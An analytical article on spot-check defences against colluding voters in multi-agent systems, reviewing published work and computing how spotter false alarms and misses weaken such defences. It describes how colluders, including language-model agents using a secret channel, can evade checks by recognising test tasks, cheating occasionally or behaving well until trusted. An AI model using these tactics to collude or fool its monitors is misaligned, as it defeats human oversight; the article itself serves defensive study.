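# Fallible spotters: how missed colluders and false alarms weaken spot-check defences against collusion

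## How spot checks protect a vote from colluders

Majority voting is a way to get a reliable answer from unreliable parts. A system gives the same task to several agents (computers, programs or, more recently, language models) and accepts the result that more than half of them return. Designers were already building voting into self-repairing computers in the early 1970s, and it is now used to classify images and choose which block joins a blockchain. A well-known weakness is that agents that agree beforehand on the same wrong answer can outvote the honest ones.

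Spot-checking is a common defence against collusion. A checking agent, called a spotter, gives a voter a task whose correct answer the system already knows, and a voter that gets it wrong loses its place. Oikarinen and Xing (2025), in *A Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Colluding Attack Defense System*, built a defence with a set of checks before each vote and another check after it. Oikarinen and Xing (2026), in *A Q-Learning Based Multi-Agent Mechanism for Collusion Tolerance in Voting-Based Systems*, added a learning component that decides how many checks to run. Both papers assume that spotters never make mistakes. Real spotters miss some colluders and raise some false alarms, and how much protection remains despite these mistakes is an open question.

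### Why identical wrong answers win a vote

Voting works because independent mistakes seldom match. Suppose five agents classify a photograph and three get it wrong, each choosing a different label. The correct label wins with two votes, since each wrong label gets only one. But if the three agree beforehand on the same wrong label, it wins by three votes to two, and nothing in the vote itself reveals the problem.

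Sarmenta (2001), in *Volunteer Computing*, put numbers on this. His doctoral thesis dealt with projects such as SETI@home, which borrow idle time on the computers of strangers and so have to reckon with saboteurs among them. He supposed that each result is wrong with probability φ and, to be on the safe side, that all wrong results match. If the system collects 2m − 1 results and accepts the answer that m or more of them share, the chance of accepting a wrong one is

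Σ (from j = m to 2m − 1) of C(2m − 1, j) · φ^j · (1 − φ)^(2m − 1 − j),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. With φ at 1%, three results bring the error down to about 0.03%. With φ at 20%, three results still leave an error of 10.4%, and Sarmenta found that doing all the work six times leaves it above 1%. Voting is cheap insurance against rare faults and an expensive one against common ones.

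The formula treats the voters as independent draws. But in a fixed pool with a known number of colluders, extra voters stop helping once colluders hold more than half of the pool. A larger vote then makes the colluders more likely to win.

AI agents can collude in this way without a human saboteur. *Colosseum* (2026), an audit of cooperative systems built from language models, includes a simulated classroom in which agents use a secret channel to coordinate misbehaviour that the shared task does not require.

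### What a check adds

A spot check compares an agent's answer with a known answer, while the vote can only compare agents' answers with each other. Removing the agents that fail the check changes the make-up of the pool before anyone votes.

Dari, Bendahmane and Essaaidi (2020), in *Optimal Method for Detecting Collusive Saboteur Smart Meters in Smart Grid*, modelled spot checks on electricity meters that collude to report false readings. If the system tests T meters at random from a pool of S that contains M colluders, the chance that exactly m of those tested are colluders is C(M, m) · C(S − M, T − m) / C(S, T). The system removes those m meters, repeats the test as many times as its resources allow, and then draws G of the remaining meters to vote. The wrong answer wins if colluders make up more than half of the G. The paper prints the two cases of this rule the wrong way round, but its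 text makes the meaning clear. In this model, honest meters always return the right data, and malicious ones fail every test because they cannot tell a test from a real query.

For a pool of 15 agents, the formula gives the following chances that the wrong answer wins. These figures are calculated directly from the formula, not taken from any of the papers. An "assignment" is one task given to one agent, whether the task is a test or real.

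| Procedure | Assignments | 5 colluders in 15 | 8 colluders in 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 voters, no checks | 3 | 24.2% | 55.4% |
| 7 voters, no checks | 7 | 10.0% | 59.5% |
| 5 checks, then 3 voters | 8 | 13.2% | 38.4% |
| 5 checks, 5 more, then 3 voters | 13 | 6.0% | 19.9% |

When colluders are in the minority and there is only one vote to win, adding voters works better than checking. Seven plain voters do better than five checks and three voters, and use one fewer assignment. The case for checking is in the right-hand column, where more voters make things worse but checks still help. Checking also helps beyond a single vote, because an expelled colluder stays out of every later vote, whereas an extra voter helps only in the round they are added to.

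Dari and colleagues found the same when they had a computer choose the numbers. With ten meters, up to eight of them malicious, and a limit of ten assignments, the chance of accepting wrong data was as high as 21.8%. With a limit of 15 or more, the reported chance was zero, and the best plan used a single meter for the real query, since a vote is unnecessary once the checks have removed the malicious meters.

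The analysis so far assumes that every agent that fails a check is a colluder and every agent that passes is honest. But checks can make two kinds of error, as can the detector pen a cashier uses to test banknotes. The pen may mark a genuine note as forged, which is a false alarm (or false positive), or it may pass a forged one, which is a miss (or false negative). For a spot check, the false-alarm rate α is the probability that one check of an honest agent flags it, and the miss rate β is the probability that one check of a colluder passes it. If a till holds 980 genuine notes and 20 forged ones, a pen with α = 2% and β = 10% marks about 20 genuine notes and 18 forgeries, and passes two forgeries. False alarms hurt customers with genuine notes, while misses hurt the shop. The table above and all results in the rest of this section are for α = β = 0.

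### From volunteer computing to two stages of checks

Sarmenta introduced spot-checking to volunteer computing as a way to check results with less computation than repeating every task. The server mixes tasks with known answers into the ordinary work at a rate q. If a worker fails one, the server discards everything that worker has submitted and, where it can, bars the worker from returning. With q at 10%, the server hands out 1.11 times the necessary work, whereas any vote requires at least twice the necessary work. A saboteur can lower its risk of being caught by cheating only some of the time, but it then does less damage.

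*Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation*, a shorter paper by Sarmenta, bounds the worst-case average error. If a fraction f of the workers are saboteurs and each worker does n tasks, the average error cannot exceed roughly f / ((1 − f)·q·n·e), where q is the spot-check rate and e is about 2.718. If a fifth of the workers are saboteurs, each worker does 50 tasks and q is 10%, the bound is 1.8%. It depends on banning saboteurs who are caught, so a saboteur who can leave after a few tasks and rejoin under a new name escapes much of the risk.

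Voting and spot checks also combine well. Sarmenta simulated 200 workers on batches of 10,000 tasks, using votes and passed checks together to estimate how likely each result was to be correct and repeating only the doubtful ones. With a fifth of the workers sabotaging, this method reached an error rate of one in a million with about three times the basic work, while voting alone would have needed more than 32 times the basic work.

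Sarmenta's saboteurs gave matching wrong answers, but each decided independently when to cheat. Levitin, Liudong Xing and colleagues studied agents that sabotage a task as a group, in two papers on grid computing from 2017 and 2018. Oikarinen and Xing (the same Xing) trace their own design to these papers. Both papers optimise the number of spotter tasks, the number of agents each one tests and the number of agents assigned to the real task, to make a wrong output as unlikely as possible within a limit on the expected number of assignments. The 2017 version set these numbers in advance. The 2018 version, which did markedly better, adjusted the number of agents tested and the number assigned to the real task according to how many colluders the checks had already caught. It assumed that the defender did not know beforehand how many colluders there were.

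Both versions run spot checks before the real task and then accept the result of the vote. A colluder that no spotter tests, or enough of them together, can still decide that result. The 2025 paper by Oikarinen and Xing adds a check after the vote to prevent this.

### One round of the two-stage defence

Each agent in the pool starts with the same credibility score, 5 points in the standard setting. The score sets how often the system picks the agent. A central program, the master agent, runs the procedure in rounds, called "episodes" in the papers.

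The master agent first divides a budget C* between spotters and resource agents, the agents that may do the real task. If a spotter costs C_s, a resource agent costs C_r, and the master agent takes N_s spotters, the budget covers at most (C* − N_s·C_s) / C_r resource agents, rounded down. In the standard setting, the budget is 10, a spotter costs 1 and a resource agent costs 2. The master agent can therefore take one spotter with up to four resource agents, two with up to four, or three with up to three. It can't take four spotters, because the budget would then cover only three resource agents and the rules forbid more spotters than resource agents.

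The master agent then draws the resource agents at random from those with a positive score. An agent's chance of selection is its score divided by the pool's total score, so agents with a record of good votes are selected more often.

In the first check, each spotter tests one of the selected agents with a task whose answer is already known. An agent that fails has its score set to zero, which permanently excludes it. Agents that pass go on to the real task, along with any that were not tested. With one spotter and four agents, three of the four vote without being tested.

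The vote comes next. If there are three or more voters, the majority decides. If there are two, they must agree, and a lone voter decides alone. A tie produces no output and changes no scores.

In the second check, a spotter tests one randomly chosen member of the winning majority. If that agent fails, the master agent declares the round a failure and sets every winner's score to zero. Penalizing all the winners makes sense because they returned the same answer, so if one of them is a colluder, the answer was probably the coalition's. If the agent passes, the round counts as a success, each winner gains 3 points, and each agent on the losing side loses 2.

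Suppose that in the first round the only spotter catches a colluder, and the other three agents, all honest, agree. Those three now have 8 points each, the colluder has none, and the eleven agents outside the round still have 5 each. Each of the three has a 10.1% chance of being the next agent drawn, compared with 6.3% for each of the eleven. An agent that starts with 5 points and votes with the minority three times drops below zero and leaves the pool, even if it has never failed a check.

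The master agent takes more spotters after a failed round and fewer after a successful one, down to a minimum of one.

Oikarinen and Xing judge the system by two measures. Reliability, R, is the number of successful rounds divided by the number of all rounds. The task success metric, TSM, also reflects how united the voters were. If N_v agents vote and N_a of them back the output, a successful round scores N_a / N_v and a failed one scores −N_a / N_v. Three votes out of four score 0.75 in a success and −0.75 in a failure. (The 2025 paper describes N_a as the votes that agree with the *correct* output. Yet a pool made up entirely of colluders, in which no vote is ever correct, still has a TSM slightly below zero, so the simulation seems to have counted votes for the winning answer, as the 2026 paper's definition does.)

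In both definitions, "successful" means that the second check accepted the round. This is declared success; true success also requires the accepted output to be correct. The 2025 paper does not make this distinction, which hardly matters with perfect spotters and honest agents that are right 99.99% of the time.

### Results with spotters that never err

The standard experiment puts 5 colluders in a pool of 15 agents and runs 60 rounds of a pattern-recognition task. Oikarinen and Xing averaged 1,000 runs for each setting and compared the full defence with a version that omits the second check. They then varied the number of colluders.

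| Colluders in 15 | TSM, one check | TSM, two checks | R, one check | R, two checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9953 | 0.9955 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 5 | 0.9678 | 0.9691 | 0.9900 | 0.9904 |
| 10 | 0.9272 | 0.9354 | 0.9622 | 0.9660 |
| 14 | 0.8683 | 0.9177 | 0.8876 | 0.9360 |

A system with fourteen colluders and one honest agent succeeds in 94% of its rounds. Oikarinen and Xing attribute this to how quickly the checks remove the colluders. They are gone within the first few rounds, and from then on the honest agent votes alone and is right. When all fifteen agents collude, no round succeeds with either version, and TSM is −0.0167.

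The second check matters so much here because of the budget. Suppose the master agent adds one spotter after each failure and draws only colluders. In round one, the spotter catches one colluder and the other three win the vote, but the second check then expels all three. Round two removes four more, and rounds three and four remove three each, for a total of fourteen. Without the second check, the same four rounds remove one, two, three and three, and clearing the pool takes about six rounds. This rough count is close to the published reliabilities, which correspond to 3.8 failed rounds in 60 with the second check and 6.7 without it. Most of the benefit comes from the collective penalty, which depends on a single verdict being correct.

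At the standard setting of five colluders, the benefit is hard to see. The gain in the table is 0.0013. Each of the paper's six tables varies one parameter and so includes one row at the standard setting. Across those six repeats of the same experiment, the two-check TSM ranges from 0.9657 to 0.9691, a spread more than twice the gain. The single check scores higher in one of the six rows and ties in another. The text also gives the standard TSM and R as 0.9870 and 0.9935, a pair that matches no row in any of the tables.

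The budget experiment supports the same conclusion. Below a budget of 6 the system works poorly or fails, and from 7 upwards TSM stays above 0.96. Over the nine budgets from 7 to 15, one check has the higher TSM four times, two checks have it four times, and they tie once, although according to the text a single check did better most of the time above 6. The paper's conclusion that two stages consistently outperform one is therefore too strong. The second check helps when there are many colluders and makes little or no measurable difference otherwise.

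Other settings had larger effects. When honest agents were right only 80% of the time, the two-check TSM fell to 0.7305 and R to 0.9052. Harsher scoring raised the TSM from 0.9530, with a gain and loss of 1, to 0.9802, with a gain and loss of 5. A lower initial score also helped, with a TSM of 0.9827 for agents that start at 1 point and 0.9474 for agents that start at 20, because colluders with a small stake lose it sooner. Severity does very little harm when spotters are perfect, but the simulations do not show how much it does when bad checks penalise innocent agents.

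### The version that learns how much to check

The rule that adds or drops spotters always uses the whole budget, even when no colluder is left. The 2026 paper by Oikarinen and Xing replaces it with Q-learning, a standard method for learning by trial and error. The master agent keeps a table with an estimated long-run value for every combination of situation and action. The situation is the last round's TSM and numbers of spotters and resource agents, and the action is the next pair of numbers. At first the agent mostly tries random pairs, but as training goes on it increasingly chooses the pair with the highest estimate. It updates the table only from simulations whose reliability reaches a set threshold. The master agent learns, sensibly enough, to check heavily in the early rounds and then cut back.

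The checks stay the same, but the vote now requires at least three agents to remain after the first check. Otherwise, the round fails. One honest survivor is therefore no longer enough, and the system collapses when 148 of the 150 agents are colluders, since only two are honest.

The standard test is larger than before. It has 150 agents, 50 colluders and a budget of 20, and it runs 1,000 training and 1,000 test simulations of an object-detection task, each lasting 250 rounds. The learned policy reached a TSM of 0.8890 and an R of 0.9348. In the same setting, the 2025 method reached a TSM of 0.8571 and an R of 0.9962.

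These TSM figures can't be compared with those in the earlier paper because the measure has changed. It now includes a bonus for unspent budget, with a weight λ of 0.3, and is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A method that spends its entire budget can score at most 2 / 2.3, or 0.870, even if every vote is unanimous and every round succeeds. The 2025 method was therefore already near its maximum, and the new one scores higher by saving money. However, the new method is much less reliable. Its reliability figure implies about 16 failures over 250 rounds, compared with about one for the 2025 method.

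Oikarinen and Xing acknowledge the trade-off, saying that they put TSM and cost ahead of R and that tuning for reliability would bring R back to a similar level. In their experiments, R rises part of the way, to 0.9693, when λ is cut to 0.05, the lowest value they report. The older rule still looks like the safer choice for applications where a wrong or missing answer is harmful. The learned policy suits cases where checks are expensive and a failed round can run again.

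Neither paper tests a clever opponent. The colluders in the 2026 paper do nothing strategic beyond returning the same wrong vote. They do not behave well on tasks that look like tests, or behave well for a while to build up a score.

Neither paper tests a fallible spotter. The 2025 paper names perfect spotters as a limitation and leaves both kinds of error to future work. The 2026 paper keeps the assumption but describes what the errors would do. A miss in the first check leaves a colluder among the voters, and a miss in the second can let a wrong output through. A false alarm in the first check removes an honest agent from the vote, and one in the second can mark a correct output as wrong. Oikarinen and Xing expect these errors to lower both TSM and R in general, but they ran no simulation to test this. Their forecast is reasonable for true success but less certain for R as they define it,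 because when the second check passes a colluder, a round that would have failed is counted as a success. They again promise to model both errors in later work, but as of October 2026 a web search finds no later paper by them that does so.

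## How a check comes to give the wrong verdict

A spot check has three parts: the agent's answer, the system's reference answer, and the rule for comparing them. A fault in any of them can produce a wrong verdict. A colluder may recognise the test and answer it correctly, or an honest agent may make a mistake. The reference answer may be wrong. The comparison rule may be strict enough to reject good answers or loose enough to accept bad ones. These faults need different remedies, and together they determine the false-alarm rate α and the miss rate β.

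### Tests that colluders recognise

A test with a known answer catches a colluder only if the colluder cheats on it. Dari and colleagues assumed that malicious meters cannot tell a test from a real query, and the colluders in Oikarinen and Xing's simulations never try to. In *Generalized Spot-Checking for Sabotage-Tolerance in Volunteer Computing Systems*, Watanabe and Fukushi (2010) pointed out that spot-checking in volunteer computing relied on the same unstated assumption, and that making tests hard enough to recognise to justify it was still an open problem. A saboteur that can recognise the tests answers them correctly and sabotages the rest, so its record looks like an honest worker's.

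Watanabe (2011), in *Sabotage-Tolerant High-Performance Volunteer Computing Based on Credibility*, explains that such tests are hard to make because they have to be varied and the server needs the correct answer to each one. Preparing them takes a huge number of reliable machines or a huge amount of computing time, and a volunteer project has neither.

Suppose a project has 10,000 real tasks and wants one in ten of the tasks it hands out to be a test, which requires about 1,111 tests. If every test is new, the project's own machines must do 11% as much work as it wanted volunteers to do. If it prepares only 100 tests and reuses them, each goes out about eleven times. A coalition with a third of the workers then receives about 370 tests, and if its members compare the tasks they receive, they will find that almost three-quarters of these tests are repeats. Real tasks do not normally come back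 once their result is settled, so the members can recognise a repeated task as a test.

Watanabe and Fukushi responded by treating the check itself as imperfect and adding a probability for its accuracy to the formula for a worker's credibility. Their journal paper, *Generalized Spot-Checking for Reliable Volunteer Computing* (2010), combines this with check-by-voting, which uses ordinary votes as the checks.

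Honest agents can also get a test wrong, and the procedure in Oikarinen and Xing's 2025 paper treats any wrong answer as collusion. The published results suggest that the simulations did not apply this rule. If honest agents are right 80% of the time on both tests and real tasks, a fifth of the honest winners who face the second check should fail it, and the reliability R cannot exceed 0.80. Yet the 2025 paper reports 0.9052 for this case, and the 2026 paper reports 0.8296. Either the tests were much easier than the real tasks, or the simulated spotters knew directly which agents were colluders. Either way, the results leave out false alarms that the written procedure would raise.

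### When the reference answer is wrong

Check-by-voting removes the problem of recognisable tests, because every job is a test. The winning answer becomes the reference, so the check fails if colluders win the vote. Workers who returned that answer gain credibility, while the master blacklists the rest and cancels all their earlier results.

Watanabe, Funabiki and colleagues (2012), in *Modeling and Performance Evaluation of Colluding Attack in Volunteer Computing Systems*, give the example of the job "1 + 1 = ?". If enough saboteurs agree to answer 3, the master accepts 3, blacklists the honest workers who answered 2 and gives the saboteurs credit. Using one wrong answer as the reference therefore causes both false alarms and misses. Workers can also give matching wrong answers without colluding, for example by accidentally picking the same wrong option in a multiple-choice question.

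Even so, in simulations by Watanabe and colleagues with 100 workers, 35 of them saboteurs, check-by-voting kept the error rate below the acceptable maximum of 5% however often the saboteurs colluded. The simpler rule of accepting the first two matching results exceeded that maximum when saboteurs always cheated and gave a shared wrong answer more than 40% of the time. The researchers attribute the difference to the way check-by-voting cancels earlier results. Saboteurs who are a minority in the pool may win some votes, but they eventually lose one, and the master then removes all their results and recounts the votes those results influenced.

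The two-stage defence also uses the vote as a reference, but has no recount. The 2025 paper calls the voted output "the ground truth" for adjusting credibility scores. If colluders win a vote and the second check misses them, they gain points, the honest agents that voted against them lose points, and the error carries into later rounds.

### How closely honest answers must agree

Even with a correct reference and an honest agent, the two answers may differ slightly. Korpela, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *SETI@home*, describe how the project, which searched radio-telescope data for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence, handled this. It sent each job to two volunteers' computers and accepted the result if they agreed. If they didn't, it tried more computers, one at a time, until there was a consensus. Different processors and numerical libraries round numbers differently, and the small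 discrepancies build up over a long calculation, so the project treated frequencies as matching if they agreed within 0.1 Hz, and quantities such as power if they agreed within 1%.

If the project had required exact equality, it would have rejected good work from honest volunteers. A much wider tolerance would have let through more of the bad results, which came from overheated hardware, software bugs and volunteers who claimed credit for work they had not done. The project could set a sensible limit because it knew how much precision it needed. Its finest frequency resolution was 0.075 Hz, so a discrepancy of 0.1 Hz is only slightly more than one step at that resolution.

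SETI@home later stopped duplicating most of the work of computers that had returned several verified results in a row, but still checked them at random. A computer that failed a check lost its trusted status until it had returned a number of valid results. This cut the share of the project's computing power used for checking from half to a few percent.

Text has no natural equivalent of a 1% tolerance. A language model can give different outputs to the same prompt even when it always picks the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite a test in which 1,000 such runs of one model produced 80 different outputs. The cause is again rounding. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and the order depends on how many other requests the server is processing. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the next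 token is nearly always the same from run to run, but the outputs diverge further after the first mismatch because each run then continues from different text.

This makes comparing whole outputs a poor rule. If only one token in a thousand differed, independently of the others, 26% of honest 300-token answers would contain a mismatch. Karvonen and colleagues compare token by token instead. The verifier runs the provider's text through a trusted copy of the model and works out which token the copy would have chosen at each position, given the same preceding text and random seed. More than 98% of tokens match. The verifier scores each mismatch by how strongly the copy preferred its own token, and flags the provider if the average score over many tokens exceeds a threshold set from honest runs. This method distinguished the full model from a version compressed to 4-bit numbers almost perfectly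 within 300 tokens.

The threshold involves the same trade-off as SETI@home's tolerances, because allowing more variation among honest agents makes it easier for dishonest ones to pass. When the honest runs came from two types of graphics processor, the range of normal scores widened. For one of the two models tested, a small increase in the randomness setting, from 1.0 to 1.1, then became hard to detect at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Detection was strong again when the provider and verifier used the same type of processor.

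Researchers disagree about whether to tolerate the variation between honest runs or remove it. *IMMACULATE* (2026) measures how far each run departs from an idealised full-precision calculation, on the grounds that deviations caused by rounding follow a predictable pattern and those caused by a substituted model do not. *EigenAI* (2026), written by the developers of the system it describes, argues for making every honest run identical to the last bit, so that a test of equality is enough. Karvonen and colleagues accept that an equality test works when hardware and software are fixed, but expect mixed systems to need statistical tests.

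All of these methods check whether a provider ran the model it promised, and they suit a pool of agents that share one model. Honest agents that run different models can word a correct answer in many ways, so a spotter for a mixed pool does better with tasks that have short answers, such as a label or a number.

### Calculating α and β from the parts

Four probabilities are enough to calculate both error rates. Let r be the probability that an honest agent answers a test correctly, and t the probability that a colluder answers it wrongly. The spotter flags a wrong answer with probability d (ideally 1) and a right answer with probability a (ideally 0).

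A false alarm happens when an honest agent answers correctly and the spotter flags it anyway, or when the agent slips and the spotter notices:

α = r·a + (1 − r)·d.

The spotter catches a colluder in the same two ways, and a miss is whatever remains:

β = 1 − t·d − (1 − t)·a.

A useful summary of the two rates is Youden's index, 1 − α − β, which is 1 for a perfect check and 0 for one that carries no information. Substituting the two formulas gives

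1 − α − β = (r + t − 1)·(d − a).

Suppose a colluder recognises a test with probability ρ, answers the tests it recognises as well as an honest agent would, and answers all others wrongly. Then t = 1 − ρ·r, and the index becomes r·(1 − ρ)·(d − a). The three factors represent the competence of honest agents, the secrecy of the tests and the quality of the comparison. Because they are multiplied, the index is close to zero if any one of them is, however high the others are.

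For example, if r = 0.97, ρ = 0.4, d = 0.98 and a = 0.01, then t = 0.612, α = 0.0097 + 0.0294 = 3.9%, and β = 1 − 0.5998 − 0.0039 = 39.6%. About three-quarters of the false alarms are real slips by honest agents, which a better comparison rule would not prevent. The table changes one part of the example at a time. The values are illustrative, not measured.

| Case | α | β | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|
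| Starting values | 3.9% | 39.6% | 0.56 |
| Perfect comparison (d = 1, a = 0) | 3.0% | 38.8% | 0.58 |
| Strict comparison (d = 1, a = 0.10) | 12.7% | 34.9% | 0.52 |
| Loose comparison (d = 0.80, a = 0) | 2.4% | 51.0% | 0.47 |
| Colluders recognise no tests (ρ = 0) | 3.9% | 2.0% | 0.94 |
| Colluders recognise every test (ρ = 1) | 3.9% | 96.1% | 0 |

In this example, hiding the tests removes nearly all the misses, while perfecting the comparison removes very few. With the 100 reused tests described earlier, which the coalition recognises almost three-quarters of the time, β would be roughly 70%.

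Wrong reference answers change a and d. If 2% of the references are wrong, the spotter will usually flag right answers to those tests, which raises a from 1% to 2.9%. This raises α from 3.9% to 5.8% and hardly changes β. The effect is far worse if the coalition supplies the wrong reference, as it can in check-by-voting, because the spotter then flags right answers to that job with probability d and the coalition's answer with probability a.

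### What a model has to assume

Besides the two error rates, a modeller has to decide whether a spotter's errors are independent from one check to the next or fixed for each agent. In the example, a check misses 40% of colluders and wrongly flags 4% of honest agents. If errors are independent, a colluder passes five checks in a row only 1% of the time, so repeated checks will find almost all colluders. But if 40% of colluders recognise every test and the rest recognise none, about 40% will remain however many checks are run. Fixed errors affect fewer honest agents, because independent false alarms hit 18% of them at least once in five checks, while fixed ones hit the same 4% each time. A computer whose processor always rounds outside the tolerance has a fixed error, while errors from a chip that occasionally overheats are closer to independent.

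Colluders can change a check's error rate by changing how often they cheat, so treating the rate as constant is a convenient simplification. In simulations by Watanabe and colleagues, the error rate of check-by-voting had two peaks, one when saboteurs cheated on every job and another when they cheated on 20% of jobs. They suggest that saboteurs who cheat occasionally do less damage per job but are harder to detect. Watanabe, Fukushi and colleagues examined saboteurs whose cheating rate suddenly changes partway through, which they expected to be the most harmful pattern. Credibility-based voting had assumed a constant cheating rate, so they limited its parameters to make its guarantee hold however the rate changed. A model with a constant β cannot represent colluders that behave well until they have earned trust.

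The two checks in Oikarinen and Xing's defence may also need different error rates. A colluder that has just won a vote has good reason to suspect that its next task is the second check. The first check also changes which colluders reach the second. Suppose half the colluders recognise every test, the other half recognise none, and the comparison is perfect. The first check then has a β of 50%, but only colluders that recognise tests pass it, so the second check misses them all. Using the same β for both checks would make the second look far more useful than it is.

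Finally, a modeller must choose whether to count declared success, which rests on the second check's verdict, or true success. Suppose honest agents win 90% of votes with the right answer and colluders win the other 10%. A perfect second check accepts exactly those 90%, so R is 0.900. With the rates from the example, the check accepts a right output in 86.5% of all rounds and a wrong one in 4.0%. R rises slightly, to 0.904, even though the defence is worse, with true success down to 0.865 and 4.4% of accepted outputs wrong.

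The difference can matter even with perfect spotters. When honest agents are right only 5% of the time, the 2026 paper reports an R of 0.41. But three independent voters with that accuracy produce a correct majority in only 0.7% of votes, and larger groups do worse, so nearly all the declared successes must have had wrong outputs. The paper's discussion, however, treats wrong majorities as failures. The 2025 paper reports an R of 0.0025 for the same accuracy, which is low enough to be a share of correct outputs. The two papers may therefore be using R for different quantities.

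### How misses mislead the learning allocator

The 2026 defence trains the master agent on declared success, because the reward for each round is its TSM. Without the bonus for unspent budget, a unanimous vote earns +1 before rescaling if the second check accepts the round and −1 if it does not. With perfect spotters, a win by honest agents earns +1 and a win by colluders earns −1, a gap of 2. With fallible spotters, an honest win earns 1 − 2α on average and a colluding win earns 2β − 1. The gap shrinks to 2(1 − α − β), or twice Youden's index, which is 1.13 in the example.

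As long as the index is positive, an honest win earns more on average than a colluding one, and longer training can compensate for some of the noise. But the bonus for saving money does not shrink as the gap between them does, so it carries more weight in the decision. If the index is zero, the master agent earns as much on average from a unanimous colluding win as from a unanimous honest one, so it has little reason to pay for more than the minimum number of checks.

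The reliability threshold for training data adds a bias that longer training does not remove. Because R also counts declared successes, a simulation is more likely to qualify if the second check misses several colluding wins than if it catches them. The selected simulations will therefore make light checking look safer than it is.

Missing a coalition can also lead the master agent to check less just after colluders have won. If the coalition voted unanimously, it produces a high TSM, the usual sign that the master agent can cut back on checks. The simpler rule in the 2025 paper has the same problem because it also responds to declared success.

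Part of this is easy to fix. Training happens in simulation, where the program knows which outputs are correct, so a designer could base the reward and the selection of training data on true success. Oikarinen and Xing assumed perfect spotters, so they had little reason to do this. Once in use, the master agent would still see only declared success, so its training would need to include simulated spotter errors to teach it how far to trust an accepted round.

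## One round of voting with fallible spotters

The opening round of the standard setting in Oikarinen and Xing's 2025 paper is small enough to work out by hand. The pool has 15 agents, 5 of them colluders. All start with the same credibility score, so each has the same chance of selection. Suppose the master agent takes one spotter, the minimum, which leaves budget for four resource agents. The figures below do not appear in either of the two papers. They come from applying the published rules to every possible draw.

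For simplicity, we assume that honest agents always answer correctly (the paper's figure is 99.99%) and that colluders always give the same wrong answer, on tests as well as on the real task. We also assume that spotters err independently from one check to the next, at the same rates before and after the vote. We use an illustrative false-alarm rate α of 5% and miss rate β of 20%. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports similar error rates for a language model that inspects messages, which missed about one attack in six and flagged about one harmless message in nine.

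### Which votes the first check can change

There are C(15, 4) = 1,365 possible draws of four agents from 15, and C(5, k) · C(10, 4 − k) of them contain exactly k colluders. Dari and colleagues counted draws of electricity meters in the same way, but with spotters that never err. Here the spotter tests one of the four agents at random. If it flags that agent, the other three vote; otherwise all four do. The table gives the vote in each case, with honest votes first.

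| Colluders drawn | Number of draws | Spotter flags no one | Spotter flags an honest agent | Spotter flags a colluder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 210 | 4–0, honest win | 3–0, honest win | – |
| 1 | 600 | 3–1, honest win | 2–1, honest win | 3–0, honest win |
| 2 | 450 | 2–2, tie | 1–2, colluders win | 2–1, honest win |
| 3 | 100 | 1–3, colluders win | 0–3, colluders win | 1–2, colluders win |
| 4 | 5 | 0–4, colluders win | – | 0–3, colluders win |

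The first check affects the result only when the draw contains two colluders. Honest agents win the 810 draws with fewer than two colluders, whatever the spotter does. In the 105 draws with more than two, colluders win even if the spotter catches one, because catching one of three still leaves two against a single honest agent.

In the 450 evenly split draws, the spotter is as likely to test a colluder as an honest agent, so each case accounts for 225 draws. If it tests a colluder, it catches it with probability 1 − β, and the honest agents win by two votes to one. A miss leaves the tie in place. If the spotter tests an honest agent and passes it, the vote is also a tie, but a false alarm lets the colluders win by two votes to one. The three possible results of the vote therefore have these probabilities:

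- honest majority: [810 + 225(1 − β)] / 1365
- colluding majority: (105 + 225α) / 1365
- tie: 225(1 − α + β) / 1365

With perfect spotters, honest agents win 75.8% of votes, colluders win 7.7% and 16.5% are ties. At the example rates, these figures become 72.5%, 8.5% and 19.0%.

Oikarinen and Xing's 2026 version of the defence requires at least three voters. That rule makes no difference here, because one spotter can remove at most one of the four agents, leaving at least three.

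### How a false alarm can hand colluders the vote

A false alarm in the first check removes an honest vote from the panel. The 2026 paper mentions this effect, but not its consequence when the panel is evenly split. Two honest agents can stop two colluders from winning by tying the vote, but if a spotter wrongly flags one of the honest agents, the colluders have a two-to-one majority.

Suppose four agents label a photograph of a cat, and two of them are colluders who have agreed to call it a dog. If all four vote, the result is a tie, so the system returns no label and has to try again. If the spotter wrongly removes an honest agent first, the colluders win two to one and the panel returns "dog". The colluders did nothing to cause the removal, and they would have won even if the spotter caught every colluder it tested.

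This happens in 225α / 1365 of all rounds, or 0.8% at the example rate. It is the only way a false alarm in the first check changes the result of this vote. In the other draws that contain an honest agent, a false alarm narrows an honest win or widens a colluding one.

The calculation uses the same α for every panel, but some detectors may raise more false alarms on panels with many colluders. *BlindGuard* (2025), a detector for groups of language-model agents, relies mainly on how well an agent's message fits with those around it. In its failure analysis, the detector flagged honest agents because they set out their working in an unusual format, and missed malicious ones because they stayed on topic and added plausible caveats. An honest agent is more likely to stand out if colluders use the same reasoning and fill half the panel, a problem that a test with a known answer avoids.

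### Adding the second check

After the vote, a spotter tests one randomly chosen winner, unless the vote is tied and there is no winner. It does not matter which winner is tested, because in this model the winners are either all honest or all colluding. The spotter wrongly rejects an honest majority with probability α and wrongly accepts a colluding one with probability β.

It helps to give the two checks separate rates for a moment, with a subscript 1 for the check before the vote and 2 for the check after it:

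correct output accepted = (1 − α₂) · [810 + 225(1 − β₁)] / 1365

wrong output accepted = β₂ · (105 + 225α₁) / 1365

Each of the four rates appears once. Misses in the first check and false alarms in the second reduce the number of correct outputs. False alarms in the first check give the second more wrong outputs to catch, and misses in the second let wrong outputs through. If both checks have the same rates, a round ends as follows.

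| How the round ends | Perfect spotters | False alarms only (α = 5%) | Misses only (β = 20%) | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output accepted | 75.8% | 72.0% | 72.5% | 68.9% |
| Wrong output accepted | 0% | 0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Correct output rejected | 0% | 3.8% | 0% | 3.6% |
| Wrong output rejected | 7.7% | 8.5% | 6.2% | 6.8% |
| Tie, no output | 16.5% | 15.7% | 19.8% | 19.0% |

The column for perfect spotters fits the published simulations reasonably well. A reliability of about 0.990 over 60 rounds means roughly 0.6 failed rounds per run. If a tie counts as a failure, the first round accounts for 0.24 of that 0.6, as expected if colluders do most of their damage before the checks remove them.

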